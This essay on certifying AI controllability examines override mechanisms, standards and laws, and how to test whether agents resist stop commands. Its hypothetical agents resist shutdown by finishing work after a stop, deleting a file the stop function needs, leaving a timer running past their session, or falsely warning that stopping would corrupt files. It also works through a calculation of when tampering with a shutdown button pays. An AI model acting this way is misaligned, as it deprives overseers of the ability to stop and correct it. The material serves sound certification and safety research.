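# Override mechanisms and non-resistance in the certification of AI controllability

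## What a controllability certificate claims

A controllability certificate is an independent body's statement that people can stop, override or correct an AI system. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards organisations, defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a controller intervene in its functioning. A controller is an authorised human or other external agent that exercises control. An override mechanism, or intervention hook, is whatever the controller uses to intervene, such as a red button, a typed command or a second program that can take over. Controllability certificates are most relevant to AI agents, in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with little human involvement, using tools such as a command line or a company's accounts.

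Two hypothetical coding agents, A and B, repair software faults and have the same stop function. When an operator sends a stop message, the harness (the software that passes messages to the model and carries out its actions) delivers it, and the agent should then issue a terminate command and do nothing more. In the acceptance test, an operator sends the message early in each of twenty tasks, and both agents stop every time. In daily use, A stops whenever an operator tells it to. B does too, unless a repair is nearly finished. Then it acknowledges the message, writes the last few lines and submits the work before terminating. Usually nobody minds B finishing first, but it matters when the operator sent the message because those last few lines are wrong.

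An inspector who examines the stop function will find the same code, documentation and test record in both agents. The agents differ in what the model does with the stop message late in a task, and examining the stop function won't reveal this. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that some real agents behave like B, confirming that a stop request is genuine but carrying on anyway and giving unfinished work as the reason.

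### Who certifies what

Certifiers use ordinary words in narrow senses. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's vocabulary standard, defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements, and a specified requirement as a need or expectation that somebody has stated. If nobody has stated that the agent must stop even when its work is nearly done, B fulfils every specified requirement.

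Stated requirements often come from standards, documents in which a recognised body sets out agreed requirements or methods. A harmonised standard is a European standard that gives products following it a presumption of conformity with the law once the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to it. Harmonised standards for AI have only begun to appear. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the European Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Journal had published the reference to EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk AI systems. Quality management concerns how a provider runs its processes, not how an agent reacts to a stop message. Standards organisations draft the standards, and outsiders find the process hard to follow. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency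 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission for more openness from these organisations.

Assessments are classified by who carries them out. A first-party assessment is done by the supplier or a consultant under its control, and a second-party assessment by a purchaser before buying. A third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user. The resulting statement is called a declaration if the supplier issues it and a certification if a third party does. Accreditation is a further attestation, by an accreditation body, that the certifier is competent and impartial. The same twenty trials could therefore support either a declaration or a certificate. The word "certified" is useful to a buyer because it identifies the issuer as a third party, but it doesn't indicate how rigorous the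 testing was.

The distinction between verification and validation separates the two agents more clearly. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, verification confirms with objective evidence that a claim is true, and it suits claims about events that have already occurred. Validation confirms that a claim is plausible for a specific intended use. The claim "B stopped in all twenty trials" passes verification, so an assessor who only verifies the test record will certify B. The claim "B will stop when an operator at a payments company tells it to" needs validation, and the trials are weak evidence for it because their twenty messages came early in a task, while real operators send them at any moment.

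### Three claims in one sentence

"People can stop this system" may mean that an override exists, that it works when used, or that the system does not resist it. Each of these claims needs a different kind of evidence.

To certify that a system has an override, an auditor only needs to check that one exists. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) give an example of a checklist item that an auditor might tick under the EU's AI Act: "There is a stop button", followed by a description of whom it serves. They recognize that such checklists are appealingly cheap and uniform, but see a danger that auditors will assume compliance without learning whether oversight works. Their alternative is an empirical trial in which people supervise the system and try to catch and override its mistakes. Such a trial costs far more, and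 its results from one workplace may not apply to another.

The assessor needs a functional test to check the claim that the override works, which means using the override and comparing the response with the specified one. The ISO/IEC controllability specification has two conditions that fit this kind of test: the system can represent its state to the controller, and it can accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. Both conditions concern what the system can do, and B showed that it can stop by doing so twenty times.

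A non-resistant system stops when told to and does nothing to prevent, weaken or evade the instruction. In a resistance test, an assessor gives the system a chance or a reason not to stop and records what it does. This differs from a stricter functional test, because a fully compliant agent may still be unstoppable if the network is down and the message never arrives. One successful stop is enough to show that the override can work, but not that the system is non-resistant, because that claim covers every stop message in the system's working life and a single counterexample refutes it.

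That claim may be unnecessary if engineers can put the stop where the system cannot touch it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues for such external stops. A model's output becomes an action only through the program that executes it, so a written refusal has no effect by itself. If an operator revokes the model's credentials, closes the account or cuts the connection, the program halts regardless of what the model writes. In B's case, the harness would withdraw the agent's tools when it received the stop message instead of waiting for B to terminate, and B's last few lines would have no effect.

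Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, distrust arrangements of this kind. They think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot, since a capable enough system may find a way past limits that looked solid. For a present-day coding agent, the external cut-off still seems plainly worth having, but it has two limits. Stopping the agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere, as Perez also notes. A person also has to decide to use the stop, so an agent can interfere with the override without touching it by incorrectly warning its operator that stopping now would corrupt the files.

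### Undermining, routing around and gaming

Undermining means disabling or weakening the override mechanism, or discouraging people from using it. Suppose an agent sorting holiday recipes tidies the project folder and deletes a file that nothing in the project seems to need. The stop function reads that file, so the next stop message has no effect, and the operator closes the window by hand.

An agent routes around an override when the mechanism stays intact but the activity continues by another path. For example, suppose an agent asked to rename several thousand photographs sets up a timer that renames a batch every hour. When the operator presses stop, the agent's session ends immediately, as specified, but the timer still renames the next batch.

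Gaming means passing an override test without being controllable in use. For example, an agent might pass because its developers trained it only on stop messages that read "STOP NOW" and its assessor used the same words. When an operator later types "let's leave it there for today", the agent treats this as small talk and keeps correcting spelling. B is also a case of gaming, whether or not it detects any difference between a test and ordinary use.

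That last qualification applies to all of these terms. "Resist" and "game" describe behaviour here, not motives. For readers who object to saying that machines "want" things, Thornley (2024) suggests in *The shutdown problem* saying instead that the agent acts as if it wanted them. Biyani and colleagues sorted the reasons that agents gave for not stopping, but cautioned that such labels do not establish the underlying motivation.

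The theory behind these worries does not assume a wish to survive either. Soares and colleagues argue that an agent can achieve more of almost any goal by continuing to operate, and so has an incentive to avoid shutdown. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", in which the agent's only reason to stay on is to fetch the coffee. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's preferences, so it does not follow that the agent will try to stay on just because doing so would serve one of them. An assessor can record what B did without settling this dispute about how often to expect resistance and why.

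### The parts of non-resistance

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and they list four minimum conditions. The agent must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least tell the programmers about them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates subsystems, which must be corrigible too. The photograph agent fails the last condition because its timer does not respond to the stop command.

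Thornley works with a smaller problem, in which the agent should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. The competence condition rules out the trivial solution of a machine that is easy to stop because it does nothing. Thorstad starts from both lists and shortens them.

| Condition | Soares and colleagues | Thornley | Thorstad |
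|---|---|---|---|
| Stops when told to | Yes | Yes | In circumstances C |
| Does not prevent the pressing or the request | Yes | Yes | In circumstances C |
| Does not cause the pressing | Yes, for a shutdown button | Yes | Dropped |
| Does not deceive or manipulate | Yes | No separate condition | Outside the paper's scope |
| Preserves the means of stopping | Yes, in subsystems too | Leaves the button operational | Outside the paper's scope |
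| Repairs it or reports the breakage | Yes | No | Outside the paper's scope |

It may seem odd to forbid an agent to cause its own shutdown. The reason comes out of a small calculation in Soares and colleagues. Give an agent the ordinary value of its task if the button stays unpressed, and a fixed payoff c for shutting down if someone presses it. Let p be the chance that the button stays unpressed when the agent leaves it alone. Tampering raises that chance by δ but costs k, which leaves a task worth v. Tampering then pays whenever

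δ × (v − c) > p × k.

Suppose the task is worth 10 and the chance of a press is p = 0.5. The agent can reduce that chance to 0.1, but doing so lowers the task's value by 1, so δ = 0.4 and v = 9. The agent then does better by tampering if c, its payoff from being shut down, is below 7.75. If it can also raise the chance of a press to 0.9 with the same loss of value, it does better by getting itself shut down once c exceeds 10.25. Between those figures it leaves the button alone, and as the loss from manipulation shrinks, this range narrows to the single value 10. Above the upper limit, the agent might deliberately do something alarming so that its programmers press the button.

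The same calculation bears on B. With c fixed at 9, the agent behaves when the task is worth 10 but tampers when it is worth 14, even though nothing else has changed. The calculation assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, and no one can measure c in a language model. Thornley proves related results for a wider class of agents. One of them is that more patient agents will sacrifice more to manipulate the button. Thorstad replies that a request to stop gives the agent information. An agent that cares what people want, or that takes the request as a sign of danger, may prefer to carry on until it is asked to stop, and then to stop.

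Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it. Goldstein and Robinson go further in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), proposing agents that aim at their own shutdown, so that one that learned to escape control would switch itself off instead of doing harm. They consider the incentive to manipulate people into pressing the button a real but manageable problem. Carey and Everitt's definition of "shutdown instructability", summarised in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), also goes further, requiring what Thornley's condition forbids: the agent must ensure that a shutdown command comes whenever carrying on has negative expected utility. A certificate should probably set a narrower requirement than either, allowing the agent to report a fault and ask for a stop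 but not to deceive or do damage to get one.

Deception, preservation and repair fall outside Thorstad's question, which is whether the difficulty of shutting agents down supports arguments for existential risk. An assessor, however, must consider these conditions, because they cover the deleted file and the false warning about corrupted files. An agent that is allowed to repair its own stop function is also allowed to change it, so where the stop is meant to be beyond the agent's reach, the assessor should require the agent only to report faults, which is the weaker half of the repair condition.

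The phrase "in circumstances C" is Thorstad's most useful addition for certification. Thorstad includes it because different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances, then specifies C as cases where the agent's actions would lead to existential catastrophe. That suits an argument about existential risk but would be useless in a certificate for a coding agent, because none of B's nearly finished repairs would fall within it. Every certificate has a C, even if it is unwritten. Certifiers would put it in the scope of attestation, the range of objects or characteristics that the statement covers. An agent halfway through moving a customer's records between two databases may have good reason to complete the current record before it halts, and an assessor can allow for that in advance, with a time limit. If the assessor leaves the circumstances open, B's supplier can respond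 to a complaint by claiming that nearly finished work was always an exception.

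## What standards and laws require of an override

Agent B stops in every acceptance trial, but in daily use it finishes a nearly complete repair before terminating. It can fail only a written requirement, so an assessor reads the rules before examining it. These rules come from an international specification, the EU's AI Act, two draft standards, a few national statutes and some AI developers' documents on how their own models should behave. Most oblige or advise someone to provide or use an override. Very few mention a system that resists, and those that do so most plainly are not law.

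### States and instructions in TS 8200

ISO/IEC TS 8200, the specification that defines controllability, describes an AI system as moving between states. A state is a stage of operation, such as working, paused or stopped, and a control instruction should move the system from one to another. Clause 5.1 sets two conditions for controllability, that the system can represent its states to a controller and that it can accept and execute instructions.

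Clause 5.2 also advises that each state should last long enough to be tested, be observable by qualified people through logs or similar means, and have a defined way to enter it. The drafters admit that a list of states may be incomplete, especially for deep learning, because nobody can determine the full range of a model's outputs in advance. B's designers could easily miss the state between acknowledging the stop message and terminating, when B is neither working normally nor stopped. If they listed only "working" and "stopped", they would have no reason to test what happens in between.

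Clause 6.1 sets at least three tests for whether a particular act of control is effective. The controller must act at a time when control for that purpose is possible and its side effects are acceptable. The controller must also use the right span of control, meaning the right subset of the switches, functions and other control points that the system provides. Finally, the control must work as intended.

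When B receives a stop message late in a repair, it writes more data even though the operator intended it to write nothing more, so it fails the requirement that control work as intended. The photograph agent fails the span-of-control requirement because its timer went on renaming files after its session ended, and no control point reached the timer. The timing requirement could help B's supplier, however, who might argue that the last minute of a repair is a bad time to stop. All three requirements apply to one use of the control at a time, so an assessor can use them to grade a stop but not to decide how many stops to try or when.

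The drafters describe a controllable AI system as a system of systems, in which one part does the AI work and another makes it controllable. They class the controlling part as an external agent, so in their view an AI system does not control itself. For A and B, the controlling part would be all or part of the harness. This leaves it unclear which part has to accept instructions. A harness that withdraws the agent's tools when a stop message arrives has accepted and executed the message, whatever the model does. If the model itself has to accept the message, B's habit counts against the whole system. A certificate that cites clause 5.1 should specify which part has to accept instructions. An external controlling part can still be within the agent's reach. The recipe-sorting agent disabled a stop function that was external in this sense by deleting a file it depended on.

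TS 8200 defines an "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for feasible control instructions or cannot execute them. A note gives communication interruption, system defection, resource limitation and security as some of the causes. "Defection" probably means "defect" here, not a system changing sides, because the definitions don't explain the word and the causes listed with it include a broken connection and a shortage of resources. Even if it does mean changing sides, the definition covers systems that *cannot* execute an instruction, whereas B is able to execute one.

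### Does "accept and execute" already rule out resistance?

The specification may already require non-resistance without using the word, since a system that resists a stop has not accepted and executed it. Its definitions give this reading some support. A change of state happens once some condition holds, and a controller's intervention can be that condition. The specification also distinguishes sufficient conditions, which bring the change about by themselves, from necessary conditions, which do not guarantee it. A stop message is always sufficient to stop A, but not to stop B near the end of a repair, because B finishes the repair first. An assessor could use this distinction to write a requirement that B would fail: in every operating state, a genuine stop instruction is a sufficient condition for halting within a stated number of seconds.

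But clause 5.1 does not contain that requirement. The drafters present sufficient and necessary conditions as types that designers can consider, and the clause requires only an ability. B has already shown that ability in twenty clean trials, though it may still fail to use it.

The advice on failed transitions in clause 5.3.4 does not help when a system fails to stop. If a system does not reach the expected state, the clause provides for guiding it back to its original state, for example with a reset, after which it can try again or stay in that state. This suits a machine that has failed to change speed, but when the expected state is "stopped", the original state is "running", so an agent that stays there has not stopped. The drafters seem to have had breakdowns in mind, and they do not distinguish a system that fails to stop because of a fault from one that carries on because its task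 is unfinished.

An assessor might still take the generous reading, on which a controllable system executes every instruction it receives. B fails on this reading, but an agent that talks its operator out of sending the instruction passes, because it never receives an instruction to disobey. The photograph agent also passes, because it ended its session on command. The condition about representing states rules out some of the remaining cases, such as an agent that misrepresents its state by reporting "stopped" while one of its programs is still running. But that condition is hard to apply to an agent that wrongly warns that stopping would corrupt the files, because the warning is a claim about the future rather than the agent's present state. Clause 5.1 therefore covers only function on the literal reading, and on the generous reading it covers obedience, which is one part of non-resistance.

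An agent must also obey the right person, because the condition concerns instructions from a controller, who is by definition authorised. A test that only counts stops would give a high score to an agent that also stops for strangers. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger took on the display name of an agent's owner and gave it orders. The agent wiped its own files, handed over its administrator rights and switched itself off.

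Clause 7 of the specification has general requirements, further requirements for systems that continue to learn, and a scheme of controllability levels. Clause 9 has headings for functional testing, non-functional testing and "retrospective validation", and the annexes contain sample records of verification and validation. None of these headings mentions resistance or evasion, but a non-functional test could still check for either, so the headings don't prove that the specification leaves them out.

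### Article 14 and recital 73

The AI Act applies its stop requirement to high-risk systems, roughly those whose use could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 14(4), as it stands in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply such a system in a form that lets human overseers disregard, override or reverse its outputs (point (d)). Here "override" means setting aside a result, such as a rejected loan application, not stopping the system. Under point (e), overseers must also be able to intervene in the system's operation, or to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

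Point (e) therefore requires an override to exist and to work, though overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the provider may leave some oversight measures to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. An assessor can still make a reasonable case against B from the article alone. Paragraph 1 calls for systems that people can "effectively" oversee while they are in use, and an operator has not interrupted anything if the stop message has no effect until the repair is finished.

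B's supplier can rely on the term "safe state", which, as Perez points out, the Act does not define. A half-finished repair may leave the software unable to run, so the supplier can argue that the agent wrote the last few lines to reach a safe state. TS 8200 describes a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. This does not resolve the dispute, because a wrong repair and a half-finished one both have unwanted consequences. The parties need to agree on what counts as safe before the test, or each will have a reasonable argument after it.

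Article 14 does not address systems that resist being stopped. Recital 73 comes closer. It calls for oversight measures that guarantee, where appropriate, "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", and for the system to be responsive to its human operator (*Recital 73*, Mishcon de Reya's online copy). Such constraints must be outside the system's reach, which an assessor can check by inspecting the system's permissions and trying to get past them. Responsiveness is nearer to non-resistance, but the recital does not specify how quickly or reliably the system must respond.

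The two texts also differ in legal force. In an EU law, the recitals form the preamble and give the legislators' reasons, while the articles create the duties. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a recital has no binding force by itself, but courts and authorities use it to interpret the articles. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, uses recitals this way. It finds no article that expressly orders deployers to keep a high-risk system under human supervision, but derives the duty partly from other articles and partly by reading Article 26, on deployers, in the light of recitals 66 and 73.

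An assessor could try the same with the word "effectively" in Article 14, arguing that people cannot effectively oversee a system that overrides its own constraints. The obstacle is the phrase "where appropriate", which *In Principle* takes to suggest that the legislators did not intend to require every provider of a high-risk system to include these features. A provider that leaves them out can therefore say they were not appropriate for its product, and an assessor who insists on them needs a reason specific to that product.

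Enforcement focuses on documentation. Providers must assess their oversight measures in the technical documentation, and Perez notes that persistent failure to produce that documentation can lead an authority to restrict or recall the system. Authorities can also act against a fully documented system like B. Under Article 82, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk, the authority must require the operator to deal with it, although this can happen only once someone has discovered the risk.

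Many coding agents may never come under these rules, because the duties in Article 14 cover only high-risk systems and, as In Principle adds, do not apply to AI models as such. The duties have not yet begun for covered systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The amendment did not change the wording of the stop requirement.

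### Two drafts on human oversight

By those dates, providers may have a European standard to follow. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft contains requirements and guidance, and DIN says it is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. An annex maps it to the AI Act, which suggests that the drafters want it to become a harmonised standard. The public enquiry closed on 7 October 2026, and DIN lists the document as a draft. Until the EU's Official Journal cites a final version, following it creates no presumption of conformity.

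The contents list follows Article 14 closely. Clause 5.7 sets functional requirements for intervention, with separate headings for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving to a safe state. Other headings cover matters that the article leaves open, such as a reaction timeframe and what to do when people cannot technically intervene in real time. A timeframe could help in B's case if it limits how long the system may take to stop, and not only how long a person may take to react, because B's extra lines would then have to fit within it.

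Only one heading in the contents list mentions testing, and it concerns testing overseers for automation bias, people's tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. No heading mentions resistance, but the text under the headings may still address it. The clause on identifying risk scenarios could require providers to consider a system that evades its overseers, and the clause on safe state transition could require the transition to succeed whatever the system is doing at the time. An assessor should read both clauses before concluding that the standard leaves resistance out.

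The international counterpart is ISO/IEC DIS 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). It extends TS 8200 and covers human control and monitoring, which ISO/IEC groups under the term "human oversight". National bodies began considering the draft in November 2025, and the German enquiry closed on 16 February 2026. DIN still listed it as a draft at the end of May. An assessor may find good practice in the document, but because it is guidance, it offers little to certify against.

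### Forty instruments, seven binding stops

Outside these texts, few instruments legally require an override. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, from statutes and an international convention to technical standards and company frameworks, and looked for three mechanisms: a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, and a duty to build in the capacity to halt. Seven of the forty contain a binding requirement of at least one kind. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which contains such a requirement. Counting those thirteen as one item makes the proportion seven out of twenty-eight.

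Only three of the seven are directed at AI systems in operation: the AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, and Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and state agencies can also require a suspension. Under Korea's law, the head of a central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to. But the responsible minister can only recommend that developers adopt the shutdown function, so nobody is required to install it.

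The other four provide for stopping something connected with the system, such as its output or a licence to use it, rather than the system itself. Korea's newer AI Framework Act lets the minister order a company to end a violation. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to stop generating and transmitting illegal content when they discover it. Its 2026 measures on human-like services require providers to limit functions or stop the service when they discover a major security threat. California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to revoke a licence within ninety-six hours of learning that the licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

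Perez reprints the binding provisions of all seven, and none mentions a system that evades, weakens or ignores a stop. The resistance they cover comes from companies. Chinese regulators can order a service to stop if the provider refuses to make corrections, EU authorities can step in when an operator does not take adequate corrective action, and Californian officials can sue a licensee who keeps using the system. These provisions assume that people may disobey strategically while machines stay inert, and in Perez's account agentic AI breaks that assumption.

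California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report certain critical safety incidents, including cases in which a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The definition excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception, so behaviour that an assessor provokes in a resistance test would normally not count. Neither law gives anyone the power to interrupt the model after an incident. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models treats people losing the ability to shut down a model as a systemic risk, and names resistance to goal modification as one possible source.

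Chatbot laws come closest to banning the use of persuasion to undermine an override. Georgia, Connecticut and Washington forbid operators to make statements designed to discourage certain users from taking a break. These laws bind the company and cover only a pause in a conversation, but they show that legislators can prohibit talking someone out of stopping, and a rule for agents could do the same.

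Lawmakers may be right not to require non-resistance. Perez found only two cases of a system resisting interruption among 1,213 recorded incidents, and argues that a law cannot create a reliable stop inside the agent if engineers cannot build one. Perez wants the law to require controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent, and would not let the agent judge whether a valid command binds it. This seems the better priority for statutes, because an authority can check whether a company has installed an external control. But a good external stop is not enough evidence to certify that the system itself does not resist.

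### What developers ask of their own models

Perez found that none of the leading developers' published safety frameworks treats the ability to interrupt a running model as a design commitment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for delaying development and deployment in some circumstances, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for halting further development when a model reaches a critical level of capability. Google DeepMind considers the chance that something will circumvent, deactivate or subvert its safeguards, but it responds to an unacceptable risk by withholding deployment. Microsoft goes further in its 2022 Responsible AI Standard, asking developers to ensure that overseers can understand when and how to interrupt a system, and to describe how to roll it back. This presupposes a working override, which the standard does not require anyone to build.

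Developers ask for non-resistance in documents that describe how the model itself should behave. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, which it uses in training its general-access models. Under the constitution, Claude should generally put safety first when aims conflict, meaning that it should not undermine appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is blunter, ranking human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

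Of these texts, the Microsoft draft would be the hardest for B to satisfy, because B puts finishing the repair above the operator's instruction and the draft requires the opposite ranking. The draft could also serve as a basis for certification, since a specified requirement need not come from a legislature or a standards body.

An assessor would have trouble using either document as it stands. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training, and plans a revision to guide development from 2027. Assessors could disagree about what "generally" and "appropriate" cover in Anthropic's wording. Both companies wrote about models, but a certificate for a coding agent also has to cover the harness and anything the agent leaves running. Training a model on a rule also doesn't show that the model follows it. An assessor can borrow the rule, but would have to add the circumstances in which it applies,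 a time limit for stopping and the highest non-compliance rate allowed for certification.

The table sorts the requirements by the claim they support. It omits DIS 42105, which offers guidance only.

| Text | Force | An override exists | It works when used | The system does not resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS 8200, clauses 5.1 and 6.1 | Voluntary specification | Implied by "control points" | Yes: the system can execute instructions, and control works as intended | Not stated; obedience only, on a generous reading |
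| AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Yes: a halt in a safe state | Not stated; arguable from "effectively" |
| AI Act, recital 73 | Guides the reading of the articles | Yes, where appropriate | Yes: responsive to the operator | In part: constraints that the system cannot override |
| prEN 18229-3 | Draft | Yes | Yes: functional requirements in clause 5.7 | No heading names it |
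| Korea, Intelligent Informatization Act | Binding | Recommended only | A duty to activate the shutdown on request | No |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Binding | Implied | A duty to fix, suspend or recall after a serious incident | No |
| The other four binding instruments | Binding | Implied at most | Duties or orders to stop a service, content, licensed use or a violation | No |
| Anthropic's constitution | Company document used in training | No | No | Yes: not undermining appropriate oversight |
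| Microsoft's draft code | Company draft, not yet used in training | No | Models accept shutdown | Yes: fail the task rather than work around the rules |

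## Checking that a stop exists, works and lies outside the system's reach

Once there is a written requirement, such as halting within ten seconds of a genuine stop message in every operating state, the assessor inspects the product to find out what means of stopping the system exist, whether they work, and whether the system could interfere with them. This inspection does not try to provoke resistance.

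Suppose a company is considering buying B. The harness will run on a server the company rents, and the model on its developer's servers. B can change files in the company's code repository, and a separate test service takes forty minutes to check each change B submits.

### What there is to stop, and who can stop it

The assessor first lists every place where the system runs and every control point. Perez names six sites where someone can halt an agentic system: the model, the interfaces to tools and services, the server that runs the harness, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Halting the system at only one site is a partial stop. If the model stops answering, other programs may still carry out instructions it has already issued. If the agent loses a tool, the harness may retry or use another. Someone can restart the harness on a different server. Cutting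 the power may destroy logs that investigators need.

The supplier's diagram of B would probably leave out the test service because B does not run there, but B's submissions start work on it that may continue after B stops. The list should also include ordinary functions that can serve as a stop but were not designed as one, such as closing B's repository account. ISO/IEC accepts using such functions as a way of controlling a system. At this stage the assessor finds stops that exist only in the manual and servers that no stop reaches.

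For each control point, the assessor then records who may use it and tests it from one account that should have access and one that should not. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person present is a child with no account. That system may have a working stop, but the child cannot use it. The opposite fault is a stop that works for anyone who claims to be the owner.

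The assessor also checks and records whether B's account can delete files that the stop function needs, change the function's settings, alter the logs, start programs that outlive the session or create new credentials. The recipe-sorting agent would have failed this check before it started work, because its account could delete its own stop file. The check shows whether a stop lies outside the agent's reach, even if the assessor never observes the agent tampering with it.

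### Using the stop

The assessor now sends the stop instruction in each operating state. B has at least five while it works: reading code, writing code, running a command, waiting for a person's approval and finishing a repair. Sending four of the acceptance test's twenty messages in each of these states would have taken about the same effort, and B would have failed the four sent while it was finishing a repair.

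Pauses for human approval need particular care. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source agent frameworks, the ready-made software developers use to build harnesses. The test workflows contained no model, so any fault came from the framework. Five of the six frameworks let a developer require a person's approval before an action. In all five, if a second action ran alongside the approval request, it took effect while the run was supposedly paused, so a person who then refused approval was too late to prevent it.

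The design of a test can determine whether it finds a fault. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through one of the frameworks, LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause, while none of the 694 actions that came in later steps or depended on the approval did. An assessor who tested only the later actions would have reported no fault in the approval gate. Language models do produce plans that trigger the fault, and in 215 of Khan's 1,200 live runs on unmodified frameworks, actions took effect during the pause. But on τ-bench, a benchmark with more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, and the fault did not appear.

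To time the transition, the assessor has to decide when to stop the clock. Suppose B acknowledges the message after one second, writes its last line after thirty and terminates after thirty-five. Under a ten-second limit, B passes if the clock stops at the acknowledgement and fails otherwise. Khan counts an action as executed once it has its outward effect and the tool can no longer undo it by itself, for example when an email has been sent for delivery. The clock should run until the last such effect.

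By that measure, tested configurations of all six frameworks let an action take effect after the program had reported the run as cancelled. The usual cause was a tool running on a worker thread, a separate line of execution that the cancellation did not interrupt. In three of the frameworks, the same tool stopped cleanly when Khan wrote it as asynchronous Python code. An assessor therefore needs to time the stop separately for each tool. Suppliers can avoid some of these faults by design. OpenAI's Agents SDK, for example, does not allow its built-in timeout to be attached to tools it cannot interrupt.

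After the halt, the assessor confirms that the system is in the agreed safe state and checks for side effects. For B, this means opening the repository and building the software rather than relying on B's own report. An abrupt stop can do damage, and Perez notes that machinery standards therefore distinguish between cutting the power immediately and cutting it after a controlled stop. An immediate cut might leave one of B's files half written, while a controlled stop would let the current write finish and then withdraw the tools. The controlled stop needs a time limit too short for B to finish a repair.

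The assessor should also restart the system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for safe resumption procedures in case an interruption turns out to have been unwarranted. Khan found that the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph both repeated the interrupted step from the beginning when they resumed after an approval. An action placed before the approval request therefore took effect twice, which would charge a customer twice if the action were a payment.

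The last step is to confirm that no activity continues elsewhere. *Distributional AGI Safety* pairs interrupting an agent with reliably tracking every sub-process that it started or delegated to other agents. Watching alone is a poor substitute because it can miss infrequent activity. The photograph agent's timer fires once an hour, so an assessor who presses stop at a random moment and watches for ten minutes has a one-in-six chance of seeing it fire. Watching for an hour would catch it, but would probably miss a job set for the first of the month. The assessor should also compare the scheduled jobs, running programs and valid credentials with a list made before the agent started. In B's case, this comparison would reveal the forty-minute check on the test service, which is harmless unless the service automatically installs every change that passes.

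### Checklists and trials

Some of these steps can be verified with a checklist, while others need a trial, and Langer and colleagues discuss the drawbacks of each. A checklist for human oversight can grow indefinitely, because someone can always add an item on the overseer's skills or the longest permissible shift. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the checklist, and whether evidence of non-compliance should prompt a new check. A trial requires people trained in empirical methods, such as psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction, and a reliable conclusion often takes several studies. The trial may have to be repeated after a software update or a change of staff.

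The testing adds up quickly even for B. Five working states, four tools and three authorised operators make sixty combinations, not counting repeated trials or changes to the wording of the message. The trials that Langer and colleagues have in mind cover even more, because they also measure whether the people in charge notice that something is wrong. A stop that works in one second helps little if the operator takes five minutes to spot B's faulty lines.

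Cheaper methods also have drawbacks for the supplier. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, nearly any arrangement could count as compliant, and an auditor could justify it afterwards as the best one possible. Small businesses without a compliance department would find it especially hard to tell whether they comply.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for instance by adding a trial when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. But B would clearly pass every item on its checklist, so nobody would order the trial that it would fail. It seems better to choose the method by what the answer depends on. Inspection can settle whether a stop exists and who has permission to use or alter it, and an auditor can repeat that inspection at every release. When the result depends on what the model does with a message, the assessor needs a trial, even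 if the checklist result is clear.

### What a pass leaves open

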